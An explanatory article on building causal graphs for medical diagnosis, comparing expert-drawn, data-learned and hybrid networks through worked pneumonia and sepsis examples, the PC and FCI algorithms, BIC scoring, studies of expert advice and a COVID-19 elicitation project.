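# Expert-built and data-learned causal graphs in medical AI: which variables and links to trust

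## Diagnostic networks, causal links and the two ways of choosing them

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow, or link, means that one variable directly influences another. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). In medicine the variables are usually diseases, findings (symptoms, signs and test results), treatments, and facts about the patient such as age. A Bayesian network adds probabilities to such a graph. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. A computer can use the network to calculate how probable each disease is from the findings available, even when others are missing.

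Clinicians can draw the links in a causal graph from experience or the medical literature, which gives a hand-built graph. An algorithm can instead infer them from patient records, which gives a learned graph. A hybrid graph comes from an algorithm working under constraints or prior beliefs that experts supply. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025), a primer for intensive-care doctors, describes the typical weakness of each source: experts bring biases and gaps in their knowledge, while algorithms return links that may be only statistical associations.

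### A network of three variables

In this example, one arrow runs from pneumonia to fever and another from pneumonia to C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that rises with inflammation. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Variable | Given | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | nothing | 10% |
| High CRP | pneumonia | 80% |
| High CRP | no pneumonia | 20% |
| Fever | pneumonia | 75% |
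| Fever | no pneumonia | 25% |

The rows for one variable make up its conditional probability table. Pneumonia has no parents (no variable points to it), so its table is a single number, the prior probability.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that CRP is high in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 patients with a high CRP, 80 have pneumonia, so a high result raises a patient's probability of pneumonia from 10% to 80/260, or about 31%. A low result lowers it to 20/740, or a little under 3%.

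The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A high CRP is four times as common with pneumonia as without it, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is again 31%. If the patient also has a fever, the network multiplies the odds by 75/25, or 3, which gives 12 to 9, or 57%.

That last step was legitimate only because no arrow joins CRP and fever. *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023), a technical memoir by one of the field's founders, explains that missing arrows encode independence. Here, the missing arrow means that once a doctor knows whether the patient has pneumonia, the CRP gives no further information about fever. That assumption probably fails for real patients, since many other infections raise both. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of pneumonia patients with a high CRP, and in 60% of patients who have a high CRP without pneumonia.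 The overall fever rates can still be 75% with pneumonia and 25% without it. But fever now multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 80/60 instead of 3, and the probability after both findings is 37%, not the 57% given by the simpler graph, which counted the same inflammation twice.

Independence fails more obviously when two symptoms can't occur together. *Learning from Both Experts and Data* (Besson, Le Pennec and Allassonnière, 2019), which describes work on a symptom checker for rare diseases, gives the example of an abnormally small head and an abnormally large one. Each can be typical of the same disease, but they never occur together. A graph without a link between them gives the impossible combination a positive probability.

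An arrow allows a dependence between two variables but does not guarantee one. The probability table gives the strength of the dependence and whether it is positive or negative. If the two CRP rows in the table above were equal, the arrow from pneumonia to CRP would represent no dependence.

Builders accept the risk of a wrong omission because missing arrows are what make large networks possible. The probability of any full description of a patient is the product of one entry from each table:

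P(pneumonia, CRP, fever) = P(pneumonia) × P(CRP | pneumonia) × P(fever | pneumonia)

Three yes-or-no variables need seven numbers without independence assumptions, and the network above needs five. The difference grows quickly with more variables. Thirty would need more than a billion numbers without independence assumptions, but at most 240 in a network where no variable has more than three parents.

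### Links that predict and links that cause

Reversing one arrow, so that it runs from CRP to pneumonia, changes the probability tables. In the new tables, 26% of patients have a high CRP, and the probability of pneumonia is 31% when CRP is high and just under 3% when it is low. Both graphs still give the same probability for every combination of diseases and findings, so their predictions are identical and no number of correct diagnoses could distinguish them.

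The two arrow directions give different predictions when somebody intervenes. Imagine a drug that lowers CRP and does nothing else. If the arrow runs from pneumonia to CRP, giving the drug leaves the probability of pneumonia at 10%. If the arrow is reversed and read as causal, the drug would seem to cut that probability to under 3%. CRP is a good clue because it is an effect of the disease, but lowering it does not treat the pneumonia. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an ordinary Bayesian network, whose arrows summarise dependence, from a causal one, whose arrows also support conclusions about interventions. The causal reading requires extra assumptions. *Distilling Causal Models* (Scutari, 2024) names one of them, the absence of unmeasured common causes.

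How much causal knowledge a diagnostic system needs depends on its task. Prediction is enough for naming the disease. Heckerman gives the example of a host who checks a forecast before deciding whether to hold a party outdoors. The forecast does not cause the weather, and the host needs to know only how closely the two are correlated. Similarly, a finding can help predict a disease without causing it.

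Choosing a treatment is different because the link from treatment to outcome has to be causal. Patients on the strongest drugs often have higher death rates because doctors give those drugs to the sickest patients, so a link that predicts death very well can be a bad guide to prescribing. Choosing a test requires both predictive and causal links. Suppose a doctor would give antibiotics whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 20%. A CRP test is then worth doing for a patient at 10%, since a high result raises the probability to 31% and changes the decision. The link between pneumonia and CRP only has to be predictive. But the test is useful only if antibiotics help people with pneumonia, and that claim has to be causal, as does any claim that the test itself causes harm.

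Explanations often mix up the predictive and causal readings of a network. "The estimate rose to 31% because the CRP was high" describes the arithmetic and is true whichever way the arrow points. "The CRP is high because the lung is infected" is a claim about the patient. Agard and colleagues argue that a visible chain of causes strengthens doctors' confidence in a system, and it may well. Yet when they show how to fill in a probability table, they make fever and a fast heart rate the parents of sepsis. In their example, 12 of 20 patients with both signs had an infection, so the entry is 0.6. This is a sound way to predict, but read as a causal diagram it would mean that fever causes sepsis. Elsewhere, the same primer correctly treats fever as a result of the body's inflammatory response. A clinician looking at the finished diagram cannot tell which reading its builder intended unless someone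 has written it down.

Builders have practical reasons to draw arrows from cause to effect even when they only want predictions. Heckerman notes that people find causes easy to state, and that a graph drawn this way usually shows most of the independences among the variables. In his small example of credit-card fraud, ordering the variables carelessly, with purchases first and fraud last, produced a graph that joined every pair. Causal links also tend to be modular, so one can change while the rest hold. If a bad winter doubles the share of patients with pneumonia to 20%, the network with arrows out of pneumonia needs only that number updated, and it then correctly gives a 50% probability of pneumonia after a high CRP. The reversed network stores this probability directly as 31%, which is now out of date, and nothing in the graph marks it as the entry to fix. A network that only predicts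 well is therefore enough for diagnosis as long as the patient population stays the same, which is not always the case in hospitals.

### From hand-built systems to hybrids

*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) is an insider's account of the first large diagnostic program for internal medicine. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, built the first version at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. It searched deep networks of physiological causes, and they dropped it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Its successor, INTERNIST-1, instead used a profile for each disease, listing 85 findings on average. Each finding had an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a "frequency" from 1 to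 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. Myers admitted a finding only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. Quick Medical Reference later put the same knowledge on personal computers. By Miller's count, building and maintaining it all took about 50 person-years.

Around 1990 a group of researchers turned these profiles into a Bayesian network. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013), a paper from that period that went online much later, describes a network with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, all running from disease to finding. Miller supplied the conversion from frequency scores to probabilities, in which a score of 2 became 20%, a 3 became 50%, and so on up to 98.5%. The original system had no prior probabilities, so the group took them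 from records of some 192,000 hospital discharges, which describe people ill enough to be admitted.

A finding with ten possible causes would need a table of 1,024 rows, one for every combination of diseases. The group avoided this with a rule called the noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease present has an independent chance of producing the finding, and so needs only ten numbers. If one disease produces a cough in 50% of cases and another in 20%, a patient with both has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of no cough, and so a 60% chance of having one.

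INTERNIST-1 had classed age, sex and family history as findings, so a direct conversion would have made them effects of disease. Henrion (2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, reports that the group reversed the arrows for age and sex. The network also had no links between diseases. In one difficult published case, the patient had mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and secondary pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the vessels of the lung caused by another illness. Mitral stenosis is a well-known cause of this condition. Shwe and Cooper's longest run gave mitral stenosis a probability of 80% but ranked secondary pulmonary hypertension 211th, at less than 0.1%, and gave 99% to the primary form, which has no other illness behind it. The missing link between the two diseases probably explains much of this error.

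Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, began with a different method of reasoning and became a Bayesian network over several versions. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) recounts that an early version wrongly assumed all findings were independent given the disease, and that his first attempt with the expert to draw the true dependencies failed. They succeeded when the expert compared diseases two at a time, and drew the whole graph in about 40 hours. Grouping diseases that a finding could not distinguish cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. In Heckerman's analysis, the added links improved diagnostic accuracy enough to justify the work. This is evidence against leaving links out for convenience, though it comes from one expert in a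 narrow field where patients rarely have more than one of the diseases at once.

Learning links from data came next. Heckerman recalls that he and his colleague Ross Shachter discussed the idea around 1988, but neither followed it up. Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published the founding paper a few years later, and by 2021 Kitson and colleagues had described 74 algorithms for learning links from data.

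Hybrids of the two methods are nearly as old. *Learning Bayesian Networks: The Combination of Knowledge and Statistical Data* (2013, first published as a conference paper in 1994) describes the approach of Heckerman and his colleagues, in which an expert supplies a complete starting network and says how many imaginary patients the expert's opinion should count as. If the expert puts a high CRP at 80% of pneumonia cases, with the weight of 50 patients with pneumonia, and the records then show it in 30 of 50 real ones, the combined estimate is (40 + 30)/100, or 70%. The starting network also supplies prior probabilities for every rival graph the algorithm considers. Agard and colleagues describe a simpler method now in use, in which experts draw the well-established links and an algorithm adds others that fit the data. If the algorithm can only add links, it will keep any wrong ones the experts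 drew.

Scutari, who researches learning algorithms, said in a lecture that the field turned entirely to data because relying on clinicians does not scale to complex problems and clinicians often disagree. He now wants clinicians back in the process, because learning from data requires assumptions that clinical records mostly fail to satisfy. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but there is some reason to take it seriously because it runs against his professional interest.

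Many current diagnostic systems contain no explicit graph. Large language models and neural networks trained on patient records have no list of links to inspect. A language model can write a causal explanation, or draw a graph if a doctor asks, but it does not compute its diagnosis from that graph, so correcting the graph may not correct the diagnosis.

### What a clinician can approve

With an explicit graph, a hospital can ask a clinician to approve the variables, the links, the probabilities or the outputs. Approval of one does not imply approval of the others.

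Choosing the variables is the first step and gets the least attention. Someone has to decide what the system is for, which findings to include, and how to divide each finding into states that do not overlap and that cover every case. This includes setting thresholds, such as 2 mmol/L for "high lactate", and deciding whether to include care-process variables, which record what staff did or suspected (such as ordering a blood culture) rather than the patient's biology. Clinicians are well placed to spot care-process variables if the list clearly states what each variable records.

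Clinicians are also well placed to judge links, at least the ones drawn in the graph. Agard and colleagues want experts to check every learned link for a plausible mechanism, and give "fever increases the leukocyte count" as an example of a false relationship they should catch. Missing links are harder to judge. The QMR network could have had about 2.16 million arrows from diseases to findings, but it contained fewer than 2% of them. Each missing arrow is a claim that the disease has no direct influence on the finding. Nobody can review two million such claims one by one, so in practice reviewers approve the arrows they see and assume the others are rightly absent.

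Probabilities are more tiring to review than links and, for most people, less natural. Heckerman built his tools because people find it easier to judge whether two things are related than to put a number on the relationship. Small errors in the probabilities are often harmless, since few decisions depend on whether a figure is 0.601 or 0.599. An analyst can vary the numbers to find the few that do affect a decision.

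Outputs are the easiest thing to show a busy doctor. Myers and his team ran about 2,000 cases through INTERNIST-1 and QMR over two decades, and whenever the system got a confirmed diagnosis wrong, they performed what Miller calls an autopsy on it. They changed an entry only if the literature supported the change, to avoid fitting the knowledge base to its own test cases. Pathfinder's expert also judged the program by running cases. Heckerman (2013) recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* that the team once replaced the program's method of reasoning with a Bayesian one without telling the expert. Such a blind comparison is a fair test of diagnostic performance, but it can't test the arrows, because the two pneumonia networks above, one with CRP as an effect and one with CRP as a cause, would pass and fail the same cases. A clinician who has approved only the outputs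 has therefore approved the graph for diagnosis, and doesn't yet have grounds for letting it recommend treatment.

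## What patient data can and cannot reveal about a causal graph

An algorithm learning from patient records cannot tell the two pneumonia networks apart, and neither can a blind comparison of diagnoses. Algorithms can detect other arrows from the records by checking which variables stay related once the values of others are known.

### Deleting links by testing for independence

Suppose a hospital has recorded four yes-or-no facts about each of 1,000 patients: pneumonia, heart failure, breathlessness, and whether staff gave oxygen. Pneumonia and heart failure each cause breathlessness, and staff give oxygen because a patient is breathless. An algorithm has to recover this causal graph from the records alone. The counts below are invented.

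| Disease | Patients | Breathless |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 36 |
| Pneumonia only | 160 | 96 |
| Heart failure only | 160 | 96 |
| Neither | 640 | 64 |

The best-known method of this kind is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. Following the description by Kitson and colleagues, it would go through these steps:

1. Draw a plain link, with no arrowhead, between every pair of variables. Four variables give six links.
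2. Test each pair on its own. Pneumonia occurs in 20% of patients with heart failure (40 of 200) and in 20% of those without it (160 of 800), so the algorithm deletes that link. The other five pairs are related and keep theirs.
3. Test the remaining pairs again with one other variable held fixed. Among breathless patients, those with and without pneumonia get oxygen equally often, and the same is true among patients who are not breathless. The link between pneumonia and oxygen therefore goes, and so does the link between heart failure and oxygen. Larger networks need further rounds with two or more variables held fixed.
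4. Look for colliders. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Pneumonia and heart failure both have a link to breathlessness but none to each other, and the algorithm separated them without holding breathlessness fixed. Only a collider fits this pattern, so both arrows point into breathlessness.
5. Work out the remaining directions. An arrow from oxygen to breathlessness would make breathlessness a collider for pneumonia and oxygen too, and holding it fixed would then not have separated them. The arrow must run from breathlessness to oxygen.

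Step 4 works because holding a collider fixed creates a relationship between its causes. Among the 292 breathless patients, pneumonia occurs in 27% of those with heart failure (36 of 132) and 60% of those without it (96 of 160). Pneumonia is less likely when heart failure already explains the breathlessness.

Percentages in real records never match exactly, so PC relies on a statistical test. A common one compares each observed count with the count to expect if the two variables were unrelated:

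G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

If the two diseases were unrelated among breathless patients, about 60 patients would have both, but only 36 do. G², summed over all four combinations of the two diseases, is about 32, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84. A hospital with a tenth as many patients in the same proportions would get 3.2, below the cut-off, so the test would treat the diseases as unrelated.

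With a small sample, PC can therefore delete a real link, because it treats a failure to detect a relationship as evidence that none exists. Kitson and colleagues warn that an early wrong deletion tends to cause more errors, since the algorithm uses the remaining links to choose which variables to hold fixed. In the original version, the order of the columns in the data could also change the final graph. PC-Stable, a 2014 revision, removed that dependence.

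### Arrows that stay undecided

PC could direct every arrow in this example only because the records included heart failure. Without that column, there is no collider to find. The algorithm learns that pneumonia and oxygen are unrelated once breathlessness is known, and three graphs fit that finding:

- a chain, pneumonia → breathlessness → oxygen
- the reversed chain, oxygen → breathlessness → pneumonia
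- a fork, pneumonia ← breathlessness → oxygen

The rules of probability show why more patients would not help. Writing P, B and O for the three variables, the chain gives each combination of values the probability on the left below, and the fork gives the one on the right:

P(P) × P(B | P) × P(O | B) = P(B) × P(P | B) × P(O | B)

The two sides are equal because P(P) × P(B | P) and P(B) × P(P | B) are both the probability of P and B together. For any numbers a builder puts in the chain's tables, some set of tables for the fork gives the same joint probabilities.

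Graphs like these are called Markov equivalent. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. PC should therefore output a mixed graph, with an arrow where a link has the same direction in every equivalent graph and a plain line where its direction differs.

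A clinician can reject the fork and the reversed chain without data, because breathlessness does not cause pneumonia, but has to know that the choice exists. Many programs return only one of the equivalent graphs, with every arrow filled in, and Kitson and colleagues note that which one they return usually depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. A reviewer who sees only that graph cannot tell which arrows the data support and which the software picked arbitrarily.

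### Searching for the best-scoring graph

The other main family of algorithms gives each whole graph a score and looks for the highest. Checking every graph is impractical beyond a handful of variables, because there are 543 possible graphs for four variables and about 784 billion for eight. Hill climbing, the simplest search, starts with no arrows. At each step it tries every possible addition, removal and reversal, makes the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change helps. It can get stuck on a graph that scores higher than every graph one change away but is not the best overall. A variant called tabu search can escape such a graph by accepting some changes that temporarily lower the score. Other algorithms use independence tests to shortlist links and then search by score. Researchers call these hybrid algorithms, although no expert takes part.

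A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021), in *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, write it so that higher is better:

BIC = LL(G | D) − (log₂N / 2) × p

The log-likelihood, LL(G | D), measures how well graph G fits data D. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the records under the graph with its best-fitting tables. N is the number of patients, and p is the number of separate probabilities in the tables. The second term penalizes complexity, because without it adding arrows would never lower the score.

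With 1,000 patients, each extra probability carries a penalty of about 5 points. An arrow from pneumonia to breathlessness adds one probability, because breathlessness now needs separate figures for patients with and without pneumonia. In the invented records above, that arrow improves the fit by about 109 points, so the search keeps it. An arrow from pneumonia to heart failure carries the same penalty but doesn't improve the fit. A weak but real link might improve the fit by only 2 points and be left out. With 10,000 patients, the same link would improve the fit by 20 points and carry a penalty of 6.6, so the search would include it.

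The number of causes that an algorithm finds therefore depends on the sample size and the penalty as well as on the disease. Constantinou and colleagues illustrate this with records of 953 released prisoners who had serious mental health problems. With the standard penalty, hill climbing found one direct cause of violence. On the same records, it found two when they divided the penalty for that variable by two, three when they divided it by six, and four when they divided it by ten. A missing link in a graph learned from a small study is weak evidence that the link does not exist.

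Scoring does not settle the undecided arrows either. BIC gives equivalent graphs the same score, so the chain and the fork tie.

### Assumptions that hospital records break

Reading a learned arrow as a cause requires assumptions about how the records came about. Three of them often fail in hospitals.

The PC algorithm assumes that the recorded variables have no hidden common causes. Frail patients are more likely to get pneumonia and to fall, but few records have a column for frailty. Without that column, pneumonia and falls stay related whichever other variables PC holds fixed, so it draws a link between them.

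**Faithfulness** is the assumption that when two variables are unrelated in the data, the reason is a missing link and not two effects that cancel out. Hospital treatment often aims for such a cancellation. For example, sepsis can lower blood pressure and staff may treat it with a drug that raises blood pressure, so pressure measured after treatment may appear unrelated to sepsis.

| Sepsis | Given the drug | Low pressure with drug | Low pressure without drug | Low pressure overall |
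|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Mild | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% |

Severe sepsis doubles the risk of low pressure in both treated and untreated patients. But staff give the drug to most of the severe cases, and its benefit cancels the added risk, so low pressure is equally common in severe and milder cases overall. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the link between severity and pressure in its first round. It then makes the drug a collider, with arrows into it from both severity and low pressure. The finished graph omits the harm done by severe sepsis and shows low pressure as a cause of treatment rather than an effect of it. Exact cancellation must be rare, but in a small sample a near-cancellation has the same result.

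**No selection.** If the hospital in the first example had kept records only of breathless patients, pneumonia would have appeared in 27% of those with heart failure and 60% of those without heart failure. PC would then have drawn a link between two diseases that are unconnected in the wider population. Something similar can happen whenever two conditions each bring people into hospital. Kitson and colleagues give the related example of a clinical trial that loses its sickest patients.

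The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes and for selection, though it still assumes faithfulness. Suppose the records also show missed vaccinations, which raise the risk of pneumonia, and sedatives, which raise the risk of falls. The collider rule now puts an arrowhead at both ends of the link between pneumonia and falls. The original PC algorithm would keep only one of them, depending on its processing order. FCI keeps both, producing a double-headed arrow, which means that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden cause.

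FCI also marks what it cannot determine, using a small circle at the end of a link. In the breathlessness example, it would put an arrowhead at breathlessness and a circle at pneumonia. This rules out breathlessness as a cause of pneumonia, but leaves open whether pneumonia causes breathlessness or a hidden factor causes both. For hospital data, this answer is more defensible than PC's plain arrow, though less definite. FCI usually needs many more tests than PC. Some of them hold many variables fixed at once, which divides the patients into small groups and makes the results unreliable.

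### What correct expert advice adds

Clinicians can narrow the choice by requiring a link, forbidding one, or putting variables in time order. They might put age and smoking history in the first tier, diseases present on admission in the second, and later treatments in the third, then ban arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. In the sepsis example, knowing that staff measured blood pressure after giving the drug would rule out an arrow from blood pressure to the drug. Constantinou and colleagues found that when only direct arrows were banned, an algorithm could still make a later event the cause of an earlier one through a variable that nobody had placed in a tier, so they banned indirect routes as well.

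They then measured how much each kind of advice helps, using six published networks whose graphs they treated as the truth. Three of the six are medical: Asia, about breathlessness, with 8 variables; Alarm, for patient monitoring, with 37; and a version of Pathfinder, for lymph node diseases, with 109. From each network they generated artificial records for 100 to one million cases, then ran four search algorithms to see how much of the graph the algorithms recovered. The experiment produced 2,590 graphs in total.

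Their main measure, F1, combines the share of learned links that are true with the share of true links found. A perfect graph scores 1, and a reversed arrow counts as half right. Without any advice, hill climbing scored as follows:

| Network | 100 cases | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Alarm | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
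| Pathfinder | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On the Asia network, hill climbing did worse with a million cases than with 1,000 because it kept adding links and ended with 11, while the true graph has 8. Some of the other algorithms did much better there. But on the Pathfinder network with 10,000 cases, which would be a large clinical dataset, none of the four algorithms scored above 0.32.

The next table shows how much correct advice improved F1 on average, relative to the same algorithms without advice. The percentages at the top are the amount of advice given. For links, this is a Percentage of the links in the true graph, and for time order, it is the percentage of variables placed in tiers.

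| Type of advice | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required links, with direction | +10% | +18% | +28% | +60% |
| Required links, without direction | +5% | +10% | +17% | +38% |
| Forbidden links | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time order | 0% | −1% | +5% | +11% |

Required links with a direction helped most, but part of that gain is automatic because the supplied arrows were correct, the algorithms could not remove them, and they counted towards the score. At the 50% level, the advice for Alarm contained 23 of its 46 arrows.

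The result for forbidden links probably understates what a clinician could contribute. The experiment chose 23 links to forbid at random from the 620 unlinked pairs of variables in Alarm, so it mostly ruled out links that no algorithm would have drawn. A clinician would forbid links that an algorithm might wrongly draw, such as an arrow from a treatment to the disease that prompted it. Forbidden links and time order also helped more when there was plenty of data, because the algorithms then draw more false links that these rules can exclude.

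In another test, Constantinou and colleagues gave the algorithms the complete true graph as a starting point and left them free to change it. Leaving it unchanged would have earned an accuracy score of 1, but the algorithms edited it, and with limited data their final graphs were less accurate than when half the true arrows were compulsory. With few patients, BIC can be higher for a simpler wrong graph than for the right one. Elsewhere in the results, compulsory true arrows often made the graph more accurate while lowering its BIC. A lower BIC is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to reject a link proposed by a clinician.

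Correct advice can also contradict a learned graph. *Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (2024), which adds known arrow directions to the output of FCI, points out that true directions may be inconsistent with a graph learned from a limited sample. We therefore can't tell from a contradiction alone whether the clinician or the algorithm made the mistake.

### When the advice is wrong

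All the advice in that experiment was correct, but no clinician is always right. If a method treats advice as fact, an incorrect link that the expert required stays in the graph however much data contradicts it. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) states that methods which assume the expert's knowledge is correct necessarily fail to recover the true set of equivalent graphs when the expert is mistaken.

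*Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) reports simulations in which some of the supplied links and directions, for example 10%, were deliberately wrong. The same errors harmed some algorithms more than others, even when every independence test gave the right answer. At a constant error rate, supplying more links and directions meant more wrong arrows. Collecting as many opinions as possible without checking them is therefore a poor strategy.

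One way to check a causal graph is to consult an expert only where the data show a problem. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, use independence tests to find pairs of variables where the current graph is missing a link or has an unnecessary one. When a link is missing, the expert decides which way the new arrow should point. In their simulations, this method began to outperform learning from data alone once the expert got at least two-thirds of the directions right. That accuracy is fairly easy to reach when the question is whether pneumonia causes breathlessness or the reverse, but it may be harder for two lab values that rise together.

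*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives the expert even less power. The expert's guess changes the order of PC's tests but never replaces a test, so the data still determine which links are removed. The method first tests the links that the expert doubts. PC deletes a link as soon as one test indicates that the two variables are unrelated, so a true link has to pass every test, and each test has some chance of deleting it by mistake. Removing a false link early protects the true links around it by reducing the number of tests they can face. If a variable has four other neighbours, there are 16 possible combinations of them to hold fixed, but if it has three, there are only 8.

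Hiremath and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this procedure reaches the right answer however bad the expert's guesses are. They also prove that, with limited data, the guesses do no harm on average if the expert is right at least half the time about whether a link exists. This second guarantee applies to the whole procedure in a redesigned version of PC, but only to single rounds of testing in ordinary PC.

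Both versions of PC were tested on measurements of 11 proteins, using samples of 100. As the accuracy of a simulated expert rose from chance, F1 for the redesigned version improved by more than 30 percentage points, while ordinary PC gained little. Guesses from a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, improved the redesigned version by 15%. Guesses worse than chance lowered F1 by about 8%. Wrong advice is therefore safe with enough data, but it slightly reduces accuracy at the sample sizes hospitals actually have.

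The 50% threshold is stricter than it sounds. The proof assumes that the expert is equally accurate about links that exist and links that don't, but most pairs of variables have no link. Someone who answered "no link" for every pair in Alarm would be right 93% of the time without identifying a single link. The proof also assumes that the expert's errors are independent, but a clinician with a mistaken theory of a disease would get a whole group of related links wrong. The guarantees also require that there be no hidden common causes, and they cover only whether links exist, not their direction.

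In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) study which questions to put to an expert. They ran eight learning algorithms on the same data, combined the results, and asked an expert to settle disagreements. In their main tests, a simulated expert was right 70% of the time about whether a link exists and 90% of the time about its direction. The combined method beat most of its rivals, both on clean records and on records with added errors and hidden variables. It began to outperform a similar method with no expert once the expert's accuracy reached about 50% on both kinds of question.

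Even with no limit on the number of questions, asking the expert about every possible link gave worse results than asking only about links that most of the algorithms had not found. Tench and Demeester suggest that when most algorithms already agree on a link, asking a fallible expert mainly risks rejecting a true one. Asking more questions recovered more of the true links but also added more false ones. With one question for every four variables, 84% of the links in the combined graph were true, and the graph contained 40% of all true links. With unlimited questions, those figures were 61% and 59%. A hospital that worries more about false links than missing ones should ask fewer questions.

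They also tested a small language model, GPT-5 nano from 2025, as the expert. It was right about an arrow's direction 93% of the time but about its existence only 66% of the time. On Alarm, its accuracy on existence was 52%, close to chance. A stronger model would probably do better, but the question is also hard because an arrow stands for a direct influence, and people and language models find it easier to judge whether one thing leads to another by any route. For example, a clinician would rightly say that pneumonia leads to oxygen treatment, but the correct graph has no arrow between them because the effect runs through breathlessness. Such an answer should go into the algorithm as a statement about order, not as a required link.

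Other recent methods estimate how far to trust each of an expert's answers. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) presents a system that learns from the description of a pair of variables whether to rely on the expert or the data. On a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, the system did better than either alone. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) treats each answer as uncertain evidence that shifts the probabilities of the competing graphs. Both approaches suit medicine better than making the expert's links compulsory, because a specialist in lung disease may be unreliable about the kidney.

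### From simulated patients to real ones

Constantinou and colleagues write that the good results algorithms achieve on clean artificial data are rarely repeated in practice. Much of this gap arises because researchers generate the simulated patients from the same graph that the algorithm has to find, and the records have no hidden causes, selection, missing values or errors unless someone deliberately adds them. Tench and Demeester did add faults, but caution that artificial noise cannot cover everything that happens in real data.

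The "true" graph is often an expert's drawing too, so an algorithm that recovers it perfectly has only matched what the expert drew. Alarm, for example, has no causal path from a kinked breathing tube to a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen). Tench and Demeester acknowledge that a language model could reasonably answer that the first leads to the second, since a kinked tube impairs ventilation, yet they score that answer as an error. ForMed, the forensic psychiatry network among the six, has an arrow from violence to age, which makes sense for prediction even though violence can't change a person's age.

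Constantinou and colleagues point out that these features bias the estimated benefit of expert advice in opposite directions. The simulated advice is always right, which exaggerates the benefit of asking clinicians, but the simulated data are unusually easy to learn from, which understates it because the algorithms need less help. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 60% gain from supplying half the arrows can't be used to predict the gain at any hospital.

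The comparison between algorithms may not carry over to real patients either. Tench and Demeester included a benchmark that always used whichever single algorithm had scored best on that network and sample. It was hard to beat, but identifying the best algorithm requires the true graph, which isn't available in practice. A hospital has to judge a learned graph in other ways, such as how well it predicts new cases or whether it agrees with clinical trial results.

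Failures in simulation are easier to interpret than successes. If four algorithms score an F1 below one third when recovering Pathfinder's structure from 10,000 flawless records, a hospital with 10,000 ordinary records has little reason to expect better results from them on a network of that size.

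## How clinicians' knowledge is turned into a graph

When a causal graph cannot be learned from patient records, people have to supply it. Early 2020 was an extreme case because COVID-19 was new, no large patient dataset was public, and the medical literature was filling up with hurried, sometimes contradictory reports. A team based in Australia drew causal graphs of the disease by elicitation, a structured way of getting knowledge from experts and recording it. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole procedure, including the parts the team abandoned.

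### Drawing COVID-19 from expert opinion

Thirty-five medical experts gave 126 hours of their time, all by video call. Most worked in Australia, which had very few cases, so they were free to take part but many had little experience of treating the disease. They interpreted the published findings using what they already knew about lungs, hearts, kidneys and other infections. Specialists in Bayesian networks, whom the team called modellers, ran the meetings. Coordinators with some knowledge of both fields helped the experts and modellers understand each other.

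Each graph went through roughly these steps:

1. The coordinators searched the literature, and the team prepared a draft graph so that the experts did not face a blank page.
2. Between 7 and 12 experts met for a two-hour workshop and agreed on the question the graph should answer.
3. A modeller took one variable at a time and asked which others directly cause it and which it directly affects. Experts renamed, merged and split variables as they went.
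4. When a new variable went in between two others, the modeller asked whether the old direct arrow was still needed.
5. After the workshop, the modellers filled in rough probabilities and checked that the graph could account for the usual courses of the illness.
6. Experts corrected the graph in one-to-one meetings. Eleven of these 15 meetings reviewed a graph from a workshop, and 10 of the 11 brought in somebody who had not helped to draw it.
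7. The team sent the refined graphs to all the experts for inspection before publication.

The fourth step is to remove arrows that have become redundant. For example, once someone adds breathlessness between pneumonia and oxygen treatment, the direct arrow from pneumonia to oxygen treatment is no longer needed.

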